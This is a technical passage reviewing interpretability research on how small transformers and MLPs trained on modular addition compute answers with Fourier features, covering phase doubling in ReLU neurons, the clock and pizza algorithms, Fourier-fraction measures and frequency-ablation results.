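
Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this cancellation in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers on addition mod 59, using 80% of the pairs, and fixed the attention weights on a and b at one half. With constant weights, the heads cannot multiply anything, so the 512 ReLU neurons must compute every product. Their main example has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most of its neurons, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance of the input and over 98% of the variance of the output weights.

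If a neuron's input has phase φ, its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to cos(w_k c + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. For frequency 12, a straight line fits the output phase against the input phase with R² above 0.99. He et al. found the same doubling in their network without attention at p = 23.

To see why doubling helps, multiply each term of the ReLU series by cos(w_k c + 2φ) and average over neurons whose phases cover the circle evenly. The constant term leaves a wave in 2φ, which averages to zero. The cos θ term leaves waves in φ and 3φ, which also vanish. Only the cos 2θ term has the matching phase 2φ, and its product contains a part that does not depend on φ at all. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

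∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ))·cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score from step 3 of Fourier multiplication.

A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral the way rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle. The neuron's phase gives the rectangle's position, its weights give the width, and the product inside the integral gives the height.

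Yip and colleagues measured how well this works for the |x|/2 half of the ReLU, which produces the wave in a+b. Over all inputs, the relative error was between 3% and 5% for the four key frequencies. They also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, using the fact that the curve can rise or fall by at most 2 per unit of phase. That limit was between 48% and 70%, far above the true error, largely because it doesn't account for errors in neighbouring regions cancelling. But it holds for every input pair without running the network, and it is below the 100% error from approximating the integral as zero.

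The phases are not evenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Independent random phases would have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to the mean, so these phases are only slightly more evenly spaced than chance.

The account fits most of the 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron not dominated by a constant had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 27 more, these frequencies differed for fewer than ten neurons. Among those 100 networks, 78 showed the doubled phase clearly (R² above 0.9) at every key frequency. The measured integration errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of their 358 combinations of network and frequency.

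He and colleagues provide separate evidence that the wave in a+b comes from the |x|/2 half. Their trained network stayed 100% accurate when they replaced its ReLUs with x², |x|, x⁴, x⁸ or eˣ, which all have an even part, meaning a part that is the same for x and −x. With x and x³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to 4.1% and 3.6%, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing.

### Secondary frequencies

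The factor |D| = |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| remains after the integration, and for some pairs it is close to zero. With p = 59 and k = 12, pairs with a−b = 27 have |D| = 0.03, so the neurons of frequency 12 contribute almost nothing to the right answer. The other key frequencies partly make up for this, with factors of 0.73 at frequency 18, 0.34 at 21 and 0.98 at 22. (Two rival formulas for the logits, known as "clock" and "pizza", differ in whether they include this factor.)

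The neurons can also fill the gap with a secondary wave at twice their main frequency. In the networks of Yip and colleagues, this wave is the second-largest input component for about 84% of neurons. For example, neurons of frequency 12 also contain some of frequency 24, and neurons of frequency 22 contain some of frequency 15, which is the same wave as 44 when p = 59. The phase of the secondary wave is close to 2φ + π.

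Suppose the secondary waves in a and b have amplitude β. The linear half of the ReLU, which contributes nothing when there is only one frequency, now passes half of them on. Multiplying by cos(w_k c + 2φ) and averaging over the phases gives

−(β/2)·cos(w_k(a−b))·cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

When |D| is near zero, w_k(a−b) is near an odd multiple of π, so the first cosine is near −1 and the term favours the correct answer. When a = b, the term counts against the correct answer, but |D| is 1 and the main wave is at full strength. The secondary frequency therefore makes the signal more even across pairs, so it is more than noise despite its small size.

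McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, and MLPs at p = 59, with 500 networks of each type at every width they tested, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. As the width grew, the secondary peaks shrank and a single wave described the neuron inputs better. They also found a few neurons whose waves had half the frequency of an ordinary neuron's. These waves do not complete a whole number of cycles over the tokens, so a DFT spreads each one over several frequencies.

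The ReLU can also introduce extra frequencies during training. He et al. initialized every neuron of a ReLU network with a single frequency k. After 30,000 steps, the input weights had acquired small components at 3k and 5k, and the output weights at 2k and 3k. In their calculation, the push towards the r-th multiple of k falls off as 1/r².

According to their proposition, even multiples of a wave's frequency are missing from the output weights, but in their experiment these multiples were missing from the input weights instead. A symmetry argument supports the experimental result. Shifting both input waves by half a cycle reverses the gradient for the input weights, and only odd multiples change sign under such a shift.

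This leakage alone cannot explain the components at 2k that Yip and colleagues found in neuron inputs. The analysis by He and colleagues covers an early stage of training, when all logits are small and the loss is not yet sensitive to which pairs have a weak signal. The components at 2k probably develop later, when correcting the weak pairs lowers the loss.

Some extra frequencies are only left over from memorisation. In a network that He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs, each neuron already had a dominant frequency when memorisation ended at about step 2,200, but it still had noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed most of the noise as the network generalised.

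### Later layers of deep networks

In a network with several layers, the first ReLU layer produces waves in a+b, so the inputs to later neurons may include "second-order" waves such as cos(w_k(a+b)) as well as the first-order waves cos(w_k a) and cos(w_k b).

McCracken and colleagues tested this in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. First-order waves fitted the first layer of every architecture very well. In the MLPs, they were also enough for all later layers, since the network kept 100% accuracy when the fitted waves replaced the real inputs. In the transformers, some neurons after the first layer had first-order inputs, some had second-order inputs and some had a mixture, and the fits needed both kinds of wave to preserve accuracy.

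The proportions depended on the training settings. With certain combinations of learning rate and weight decay, first-order waves gave the best fit for nearly all neurons in the second layer of a two-layer transformer, but such combinations were rare. The pattern found in the mod-113 model, with first-order waves before the neurons and second-order waves after them, is therefore most reliable for one-layer networks.

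### The Fourier fraction

All the fits above require the analyst to choose frequencies or a threshold. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, introduced a measure that avoids both choices. Their "Fourier fraction" is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that depends only on a+b. To compute it:

1. Record every neuron's activation for all p² pairs and subtract the neuron's mean.
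2. For each neuron, average the result over the p pairs that have the same sum mod p.
3. Replace each value by the average for its sum, add up the squares over all pairs and neurons, and divide by the same total for the values from step 1.

In terms of the two-dimensional DFT, the fraction is the power at all points (k, k) with k ≠ 0, divided by the total power excluding the constant term. If every neuron depended only on a+b, the fraction would be 1. A neuron that depends only on a gives 0, because each group of pairs with the same sum contains every value of a exactly once. A random pattern over the pairs gives 1/(p+1) on average, or about 0.03 for p = 31.

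A network can solve the task perfectly with a fraction far below 1. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that an optimal network of squaring neurons has a fraction of 2/5, the 40% in the table above. For ideal ReLU neurons whose input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, the main wave in a+b holds 10.9% of the variance, and its higher multiples bring the total to 11.4%.

Their experiments with ReLU networks ended very close to that figure. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons at p = 31, using an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length regardless of gradient size. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, as the neurons reorganised around a+b, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose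 from zero to between 92% and 98%.

The activations were useful before the network's own output layer could use them. At regular intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the current activations, using only the training pairs. In every run, they first measured 90% held-out accuracy with this separate layer at update 6,500, whereas the network itself took between 9,631 and 11,665 updates to reach it.

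They also proved that such a period can occur. For primes of 101 or more and specially constructed starting weights, the fraction rises by more than 0.0998 while the training loss stays within 0.0201 of its value for a uniform guess. The proof does not show that ordinary random starting weights lead to such a period.

In deeper networks the result depended on tuning. At p = 31, between 38 and 40 of 40 networks with three, four or five hidden layers met a criterion that required a rising fraction, high held-out accuracy and a nearly flat loss. No networks met the criterion at p = 23 with the same settings.

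For a one-layer transformer at p = 113, the Fourier fraction was measured at a different point, in the vector that the network multiplies by the unembedding matrix. It rose there by between 0.78 and 0.83 in all ten runs, far above the 0.114 of ideal ReLU neurons that receive separate waves in a and b. This is probably because the vector already sums the contributions of many neurons, so most of the separate waves in a and b have cancelled. Fourier fractions are therefore comparable only between networks with the same activation function, measured at the same point.

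Because the measure adds up all frequencies, it can't distinguish a network with five key frequencies from one that uses all 56. A rise in the measure can mean either that the waves in a+b grew or that everything else shrank, as happens when weight decay removes a memorised solution.

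## The Fourier spectrum of the logits

If a network performs Fourier multiplication, its logit for each candidate answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the key frequencies. The logits depend on a, b and c, so the mod-113 model's logits fill a 113 × 113 × 113 table with about 1.44 million entries. The formula has only one adjustable weight for each frequency, so a close fit would be unlikely by chance.

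### Twenty components in five blocks

Nanda and colleagues computed the spectrum of this table in two steps:

1. For each candidate c, apply the two-dimensional DFT to the 113 × 113 table of logits over a and b. Each product of a wave in a and a wave in b then has 113 coefficients, one for each c.
2. For each product, take the norm of its 113 coefficients.

To see what pattern to expect, write u = w_k a and v = w_k b as before and expand one term of the formula:

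cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k c)·(cos u·cos v − sin u·sin v) + sin(w_k c)·(sin u·cos v + cos u·sin v).

Only four products of a wave in a and a wave in b appear, with these coefficients:

| | cos v | sin v |
|---|---|---|
| **cos u** | cos(w_k c) | sin(w_k c) |
| **sin u** | sin(w_k c) | −cos(w_k c) |

The squares of cos(w_k c) sum to p/2 over all candidates c, as do the squares of sin(w_k c), so the four products have equal norms. In a plot that places the cosine and sine of each frequency next to each other, these products form a 2 × 2 block. Five key frequencies therefore give five blocks, with 20 components in total. Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the mod-113 model, where only 20 of the 12,769 components had a significant norm.

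A network that computed a−b would produce the same blocks, so one also has to check the signs of the coefficients.

### The direction for cos(w_14 c)

The neuron-logit map W_L provides those coefficients. The pattern cos(w_14 c) enters the logits with strength u_14·MLP(a, b), which should be a multiple of cos(w_14(a+b)). When Nanda and colleagues applied the two-dimensional DFT to this strength, the two largest terms were

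44.6·cos u·cos v − 43.6·sin u·sin v.

The cosine and sine products have opposite signs, as in the expansion of cos(u+v). The expression equals 44.1·cos(u+v) + 0.5·cos(u−v), so the wave in a−b has only about 0.01% of the power of the wave in a+b. The wave 44.1·cos(w_14(a+b)) explains 93.2% of the variance. Nearly all of the remaining 6.8% must therefore lie in smaller terms elsewhere in the spectrum.

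The direction for sin(w_14 c) gives 44.1·sin(w_14(a+b)), with an FVE of 93.5%. It matters that the two amplitudes agree. If the cosine part had amplitude A and the sine part B, their sum would be

½(A+B)·cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + ½(A−B)·cos(w_k(a+b+c)),

and the second term would favour some sums over others. In the mod-113 model, the two amplitudes differ by less than 3% at every key frequency. One of the four other seeds has amplitudes of 98.2 and 81.3 at frequency 40, which makes the unwanted wave about 9% as large as the wanted one.

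A single wave explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten directions of the mod-113 model, and 92.7% to 99.3% in each of the 30 directions of the other four seeds.

### Fitting the whole table

Nanda and colleagues also fitted all the logits at once with Σ_k α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), using least squares to find the five weights α_k. The fit explains 95% of the variance. When they replaced the logits with the fitted values, test loss fell from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 4.7×10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% slightly worsened the network's performance.

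This can happen even if the remainder is not pure noise. The fitted logits depend only on a+b−c, so the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for every pair, while in the real logits it varies. Loss falls roughly exponentially as the margin grows, so the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the average loss. Making all margins equal can therefore lower the loss even if their mean stays the same.

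The same kind of fit explains between 84% and 99% of the variance in 23 of the 27 networks whose Gini coefficients appear above. The four exceptions seem to have two different causes.

For one network, trained on 80% of the pairs, Nanda and colleagues list only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. The fit explains 63.9% of the logit variance, although the network's test loss is only 5.8×10⁻⁷. The directions of W_L at these two frequencies give clean waves in a+b, with an average FVE of 94.1%. Roughly 30% of the logit variance must therefore lie in other patterns over c, either at frequencies missing from the list or in an offset shared by all candidates. A longer list of key frequencies would probably have improved the fit.

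The other three exceptions are the networks with a dropout rate of 0.2, where the fit explains 71% to 74%. Nanda and colleagues list eight or nine frequencies for each, but the fit is weaker because single waves explain only 65% to 71% of the variance along the directions of W_L. These networks also have much higher test losses, between 0.2 and 0.45.

### A low fit with correct answers

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports much lower figures for MLPs with two hidden layers trained on addition mod 31. A fit with the full set of waves in a+b−c explained 57% of the logit variance after ordinary backpropagation with the Adam optimiser, and 42% when the researchers rescaled every first-layer neuron's gradient to the same size. The fit included every frequency, so missing frequencies cannot explain the lower figures.

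Waves fitted only to the training pairs gave, on their own, the right answer for every held-out pair under both rules. The full networks were less accurate, scoring 99.8% and 97.6% on the test pairs.

This test is easy to pass. When the fit can use every frequency, it amounts to averaging the logits at each offset a+b−c over the training pairs. The network ranks the right answer first for every training pair, so the average at offset 0 has to be the highest. Even a network that had only memorised its training pairs would pass. The fitted part can therefore classify perfectly while explaining almost any share of the variance.

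The full network can be nearly always right even though about half of its logit variance is not explained by the fit, because variance counts all 31 candidates equally, while the answer depends only on which candidate ranks first. If all 15 frequencies had equal weight, the fitted logits would be constant except for a spike of height 1 at the right answer, and their standard deviation would be only 0.18. Adding a remainder with the same variance would reduce the explained share to 50%, but the spike would still be 5.7 standard deviations high. Random variation of that size would rarely lift a wrong answer above the right one.

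The remainder differs a good deal between runs. Its correlation across networks with different starting weights is only 0.235, which *Grokking Can Be Steered* treats as little evidence that the networks share a second computation. Some of this correlation could come from the training pairs the networks had in common.

The loss function probably contributes too. Cross-entropy does not change if the network adds the same number to all 31 logits, and it depends very little on the order of the wrong answers once the right answer has a much higher logit. The logits can therefore vary in ways that lower the FVE but barely affect the loss. The same fit explained 90% of the variance in networks trained with deep feedback control, a learning rule in which a controller pushes the output towards 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. These targets constrain the outputs for the wrong answers much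 more tightly than cross-entropy does.

### Clock and pizza logits

A good fit can also be misleading, because a different formula produces a similar spectrum. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59 and compared two formulas for what a single frequency contributes to the logits:

- clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|·cos(w_k(a+b−c))

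The clock formula is the one from Fourier multiplication, in which the network adds two angles. In the pizza version, the network takes the midpoint between the two tokens' positions on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w_k(a−b)/2)·(cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the "slice" of the disc that contains the midpoint. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small when a and b lie nearly opposite each other. This is the factor |D| that remains when ReLU neurons have equal phases for a and b.

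The factor does not depend on c, and for odd p it is never zero. Both formulas therefore rank the candidates in the same order and have the same accuracy.

Explained variance only partly separates the clock and pizza formulas. The average of |cos| over a full cycle is 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so the squared correlation between the two formulas is (2/π)²/½ = 8/π², or about 0.81. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same figure from artificial logit tables, where waves of either form explain 0.81 of the variance in a table built from the other. A clock fit of 81% could therefore come from a pure pizza network or a noisy clock network.

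Fitting both the clock and pizza formulas is more informative. Zhong and colleagues fitted both to the logits of Model A, their transformer with constant attention, after reducing its embedding to one circle at a time. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. In the MLPs with p = 31, adding pizza waves to a clock fit raised the share of variance explained by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza table.

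The full two-dimensional spectrum also contains a trace of the pizza factor. With x = w_k(a−b), its Fourier series is

|cos(x/2)| = (2/π)·(1 + (2/3)·cos x − (2/15)·cos 2x + …).

Multiplying the first term by cos(w_k(a+b−c)) gives the clock formula. Multiplying the second term by the same factor gives cos(w_k(2a−c)) and cos(w_k(2b−c)), each of which depends on only one of the inputs a and b. These account for nearly all of the missing 19%. A pure pizza network should therefore have four extra components for each key frequency, at frequency 2k along the edges of the plot. They should be about half as high as the components in the 2 × 2 block. The mod-113 model has no significant components outside its five blocks, so its logits do not have the pure pizza form.

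This is surprising because ReLU neurons have to compute its products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. The secondary waves that Yip and colleagues found at twice a neuron's main frequency may explain this, because they contribute a term in cos x with the opposite sign. If the secondary waves had about 18% of the amplitude of the main ones, they would cancel the second term of the series, and the clock formula would explain about 99% of the logit variance even in a network that relies entirely on ReLUs.

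Zhong and colleagues found such waves in the embedding of Model A and called them "accompanying pizzas". The waves had little effect on that model's final answers. They appear to matter more early in training, when removing one from a network with constant attention lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

### Distance irrelevance

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues introduced a statistic called distance irrelevance. Let L(a, b) be the logit that the network gives to the correct answer for the pair (a, b). Then

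q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a−b = d) / (standard deviation of L among all pairs).

For pure pizza logits, L depends only on a−b, so it is constant within each group of pairs with the same difference, and q = 0. If L does not depend on a−b, it varies about as much within each group as across the whole table, and q is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B, a transformer with ordinary attention. They give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for clock networks.

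The share of the variance of L that depends on a−b is at most 1 − q². This bound is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B. At the boundary of q = 0.4 the bound is 84%, so a network just inside the clock range might still depend heavily on a−b.

The statistic also does not measure how much L varies. For ideal clock logits, L is the same for every pair and q is 0/0, so in a real clock network q describes the pattern of the imperfections. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in Model B, these imperfections varied with a+b. They suspect that an inexact final step is the cause. Unequal cosine and sine amplitudes, like those at frequency 40 above, would have this effect.

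Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a larger share. This comparison covers only networks whose first four principal components were nearly pure waves. These made up 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task. Because PCA can mix frequencies, some of the excluded networks may also have used ordinary circles.

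The type of attention alone does not determine whether a network learns the pizza algorithm. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza network (q = 0.156) with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

A high q also does not show that attention multiplies the waves. The MLPs in *Grokking Can Be Steered* have no attention, but q was above 0.97 for every learning rule that generalised. Random noise would give a q of about 0.98 at p = 31, so the MLPs' correct logits show practically no dependence on a−b.

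*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a calculation that probably explains this. It considers ReLU neurons that have separate input weights for a and b, so the phases φ₁ and φ₂ of the two waves can differ. Each neuron's output weights have phase φ₁ + φ₂. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and cover the circle evenly, averaging over the neurons gives

(4/3π²)·cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

With equal phases, the same average is (2/3π)·|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|·cos(w_k(a+b−c)). With independent phases, the pizza factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| becomes its mean, 2/π, for every pair (a, b), which gives exactly the clock formula. The calculation is for a network with one hidden layer. The MLPs with p = 31 have two, but they also receive a and b through separate weights. Zhong and colleagues likewise measured very high values of q in an MLP that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them.

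### One computation or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

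In McCracken and colleagues' account, a frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. A neuron is active when the correct answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Adding up several frequencies leaves one number that scores highly on all of them. This description fits clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs, because nearly all of their first-layer neurons receive one wave in a plus one wave in b. But the description is high-level, and McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out the same steps.

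Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that constant and ordinary attention lead to essentially the same representation. They examine what the inputs to all neurons of one frequency, taken together, can encode. If each neuron's phases for a and b are equal, all the inputs are combinations of two quantities, cos u + cos v and sin u + sin v. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, so the inputs form a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs are combinations of cos u, sin u, cos v and sin v, which form a torus. The inputs in both cases lack cos(u+v) and sin(u+v), which a clock network would need to compute before its neurons.

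The theorem assumes that every neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. That assumption excludes the clock, so the evidence against the clock has to come from measurements. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a pizza and one as a clock. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance of the neuron inputs at the frequency they examined, as expected for a disc.

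They also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded where each neuron was most active. In transformers with either kind of attention, most neurons peaked at pairs with a close to b. They compared the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. It was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, but 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind and MLPs that concatenated the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues used far stronger weight decay and trained on 80% of the pairs instead of 90%, so the proportions may differ in their networks.

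Zhong and colleagues could accept much of this and still maintain the distinction. They define a pizza by the pattern of its logits, not by its circuit, because several circuits can produce the same factor. Even with a disc at its neuron inputs, Model B has correct logits that depend much less on a−b than Model A's do.

A second measure, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings must respond equally to small changes in either one, and Model A scores 0.99. Multiplying the embeddings generally breaks this symmetry, and Model B scores 0.33.

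When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied both measures to their own networks, the values for the two kinds of attention overlapped on each measure. But the discrepancy was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance, which is a large difference for networks that are said to do the same thing.

The disc and the asymmetric gradients are compatible, because the disc describes the neuron inputs for actual pairs of tokens, while a gradient also reflects changes that produce embeddings no token has. Attention could supply a small product term that adds little variance to the neuron inputs but strongly affects the gradients. In transformers with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find some neurons that receive a wave in a+b as well as separate waves in a and b, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity.

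Zhong and colleagues also allow for hybrids, in which some circles use the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. The mod-113 model has a hybrid mechanism, dividing the multiplication between attention heads and neurons. This division hardly shows in its logits, because single waves in a+b explain at least 93% of the variance along the directions for all five frequencies.

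## What removing frequencies does to the network

To find out which frequencies a network depends on, researchers set chosen Fourier components to zero, transform back, and measure the loss or accuracy again. This is called frequency ablation. It is needed because a frequency can have high power in the spectrum even if the network depends on it very little. For example, the embedding of the mod-113 model has six strong frequencies, but the later weights make little use of one of them.

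A component is necessary to the trained network if removing it raises the loss, and a few components are sufficient if the network still performs well with only those. Neither result implies the other, because a network with spare frequencies may not depend on any particular one of them, and it may depend on a component that achieves nothing on its own.

The meaning of the result also depends on where the deletion takes place, because all later steps then run on altered input:

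| Intervention | What it alters | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting logit components | The final scores | Only the softmax |
| Projecting activations | The vector of neuron activations | W_L, which is linear |
| Filtering input weights | The waves that reach the neurons | The neurons and all later layers |
| Deleting neurons | Every frequency in the chosen neurons | The rest of the network |

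### Deleting components of the logits

Nanda and colleagues applied the two-dimensional DFT to the logits of the mod-113 model, set one frequency at a time to zero and measured the loss. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss markedly, while deleting any one of the other 51 did not raise it. The second result is less informative because those 51 frequencies have almost no power in the logits.

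Deleting everything except 40 components belonging to the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 7.24×10⁻⁸. The count fits eight components per frequency: a cosine and a sine in a alone, the same in b alone, and their four products. The five key frequencies together are therefore sufficient for low loss, and removing any one of them raises it.

Four networks with the same set-up but different random seeds gave the same pattern:

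| Seed | Test loss | Without the key frequencies | With only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07×10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7×10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.10×10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2×10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.05×10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5×10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.33×10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0×10⁻⁸ |

Without their key frequencies, all four networks have a loss above ln 113 = 4.73, which is the loss of a network that gives all 113 candidates the same probability.

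### Why the loss can exceed chance

A network does worse than a uniform guess when it assigns too much probability to wrong answers. Deleting the key frequencies removes the part of the logits that favours the right answer, but leaves by-products that still raise some candidates and lower others. If these remaining logits behave like Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, unrelated to the right answer, the average loss is about ln p + s²/2. With p = 113 and s = 1, the loss would be about 5.23, compared with 4.73 for a uniform guess.

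Seed 2 probably has the highest loss because it has the strongest waves, and stronger waves generally come with stronger by-products. Its largest wave in a+b has an amplitude of about 325 along the directions of W_L, while no wave in the other three seeds exceeds 157.

Deleting the remainder helps because it evens out the margins, much as fitting the whole table did. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so if several pairs share a right answer, averaging their logits can't give a higher loss than the average of their losses. Keeping only the constant term and all the waves in a+b averages the logits over the p pairs with the same sum mod p. The deletion therefore cannot raise the average loss over all pairs, whatever the network.

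For example, suppose that two input pairs have the same right answer and that only one wrong answer, the same for both, contributes noticeably to the loss. If the right answer's logit is higher than that wrong answer's by 14 for one pair and 18 for the other, the losses are about 8.3×10⁻⁷ and 1.5×10⁻⁸, with a mean of 4.2×10⁻⁷. Averaging the logits over the two pairs makes the difference 16 for both and reduces the loss to 1.1×10⁻⁷, just over a quarter of the earlier mean.

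If a deletion removes every wave in a+b, the average logits are the same for every sum, so by convexity the average loss over all pairs is at least ln p.

An improvement after deleting the remainder is weak evidence for Fourier multiplication, because any network would improve if all the waves in a+b were kept. The mod-113 model's improvement is more informative because it requires keeping only five of the 56 frequencies.

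### Addition and subtraction compared

Furuta and colleagues measured these effects separately in one-layer transformers with p = 97. They divided the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a remainder that contains everything else. A full two-dimensional DFT leaves no remainder, so their "frequencies" presumably cover only waves in the sum, or in the difference for subtraction. The table shows the loss with different parts of the logits in place:

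| Parts of the logits kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.01×10⁻⁷ | 1.34×10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 4.99×10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 4.99×10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and remainder | 1.02×10⁻⁷ | 5.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies | 4.58 | 7.7 |
| Remainder | 5.39 | 21.8 |
| Other frequencies and remainder | 5.38 | 21.9 |

The other frequencies hardly matter for addition. On their own they give a loss of 4.58, almost exactly the ln 97 = 4.57 of a uniform guess, so their logits must be nearly flat. The remainder alone gives a loss of 5.39, which corresponds to logit noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3. This noise is small compared with the lead of 16 or more that the correct logit needs for a loss of 10⁻⁷, but removing it still halves the loss.

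For subtraction, every deletion raised the loss. Removing the other frequencies raised it 40-fold, although only to 5.3×10⁻⁶, and removing the remainder raised it to 0.56. Furuta and colleagues also found several "dependent" frequencies, which are not key frequencies but still raise the loss when removed. They conclude that the subtraction networks hold useful information at all frequencies and even in the remainder.

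The subtraction networks are less tidy. There is no obvious trigonometric reason for this, since replacing b with −b only changes the sign of sin(w_k b). The reason may be that the two numbers share one embedding table and these transformers had no positional vectors, so the later weights had to distinguish a from b in some other way.

The averaging argument also applies to subtraction, with differences in place of sums, and it casts some doubt on the figure of 0.56. If the key and other frequencies together included the constant term and every wave in a−b, deleting the remainder could not raise the average loss over all pairs. So if the networks also had a low loss on their test pairs, the remainder must contain the constant term or part of the dependence on a−b. The constant term is plausible, because it would fall into the remainder if Furuta and colleagues counted only frequencies 1 to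 48. The result may therefore depend partly on how they divided the logits.

Ablations in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) suggest that subtraction doesn't always require a broad spread of frequencies. The study tested five Fourier components of the MLP activations in networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. These components were patterns in a+b for addition and in a−b for subtraction. Keeping only these five and the mean activation preserved the solution, while removing them lowered mean accuracy by 0.987 to 0.996. The study measured accuracy and the table reports losses, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other.

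### Projecting and replacing activations

Nanda and colleagues projected the mod-113 model's neuron activations onto the ten directions that W_L uses for the key frequencies and discarded the rest. The loss fell by half, to 1.19×10⁻⁷. When they instead removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, again worse than a uniform guess. The logits could then come only from the small residual of W_L and the small path that bypasses the neurons.

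This projection tests something slightly different from deleting logit components. Deleting components selects patterns over a and b, while the projection selects patterns over the candidate answers c, such as cos(w_14 c), regardless of how they depend on a and b.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of the 433 single-frequency neurons with the fitted degree-2 polynomials. This raised the loss by only 3%, from 2.41×10⁻⁷ to 2.48×10⁻⁷, and left accuracy unchanged.

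A stricter replacement kept only the parts of each polynomial that are waves in a+b, and the loss fell by 77%, to 5.54×10⁻⁸. These parts make up only a small share of a typical neuron's output, so removing most of the neurons' output can improve the network.

However, this test is not independent of the deletions in the logits. W_L is linear, so filtering the waves over a and b before it gives the same result as filtering them after it. So, apart from the bypass path, keeping only waves in a+b in every neuron has the same effect as keeping only those waves in the logits. The same is true of the ablations in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* if only linear steps follow the activations.

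In other networks too, a few frequencies can be enough for high accuracy while leaving much of the variance unexplained. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an ablation based on the five strongest frequencies of W_L, which preserved more than 99% test accuracy in the transformers that generalised. In the version with LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, accuracy was 99.98%, although the dominant frequencies explained at most about 54% of the variance in the neurons.

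### Loss, accuracy and spare frequencies

Loss can rise greatly without the network making mistakes. A loss of 2.4×10⁻⁷ corresponds to the correct answer's logit leading a single rival's by about 15. If a deletion halved that lead for every pair, the loss would rise to about 5×10⁻⁴, some 2,000 times higher, but every answer would still be correct. The deletions of single frequencies in the mod-113 model therefore show that the loss depends on each of the five frequencies, but not that the network needs all five to answer correctly.

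Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, measured accuracy instead. The network was recurrent, so it read one token at a time and updated an internal state of 256 numbers. It learned addition mod 113 from 30% of the pairs and used six frequencies.

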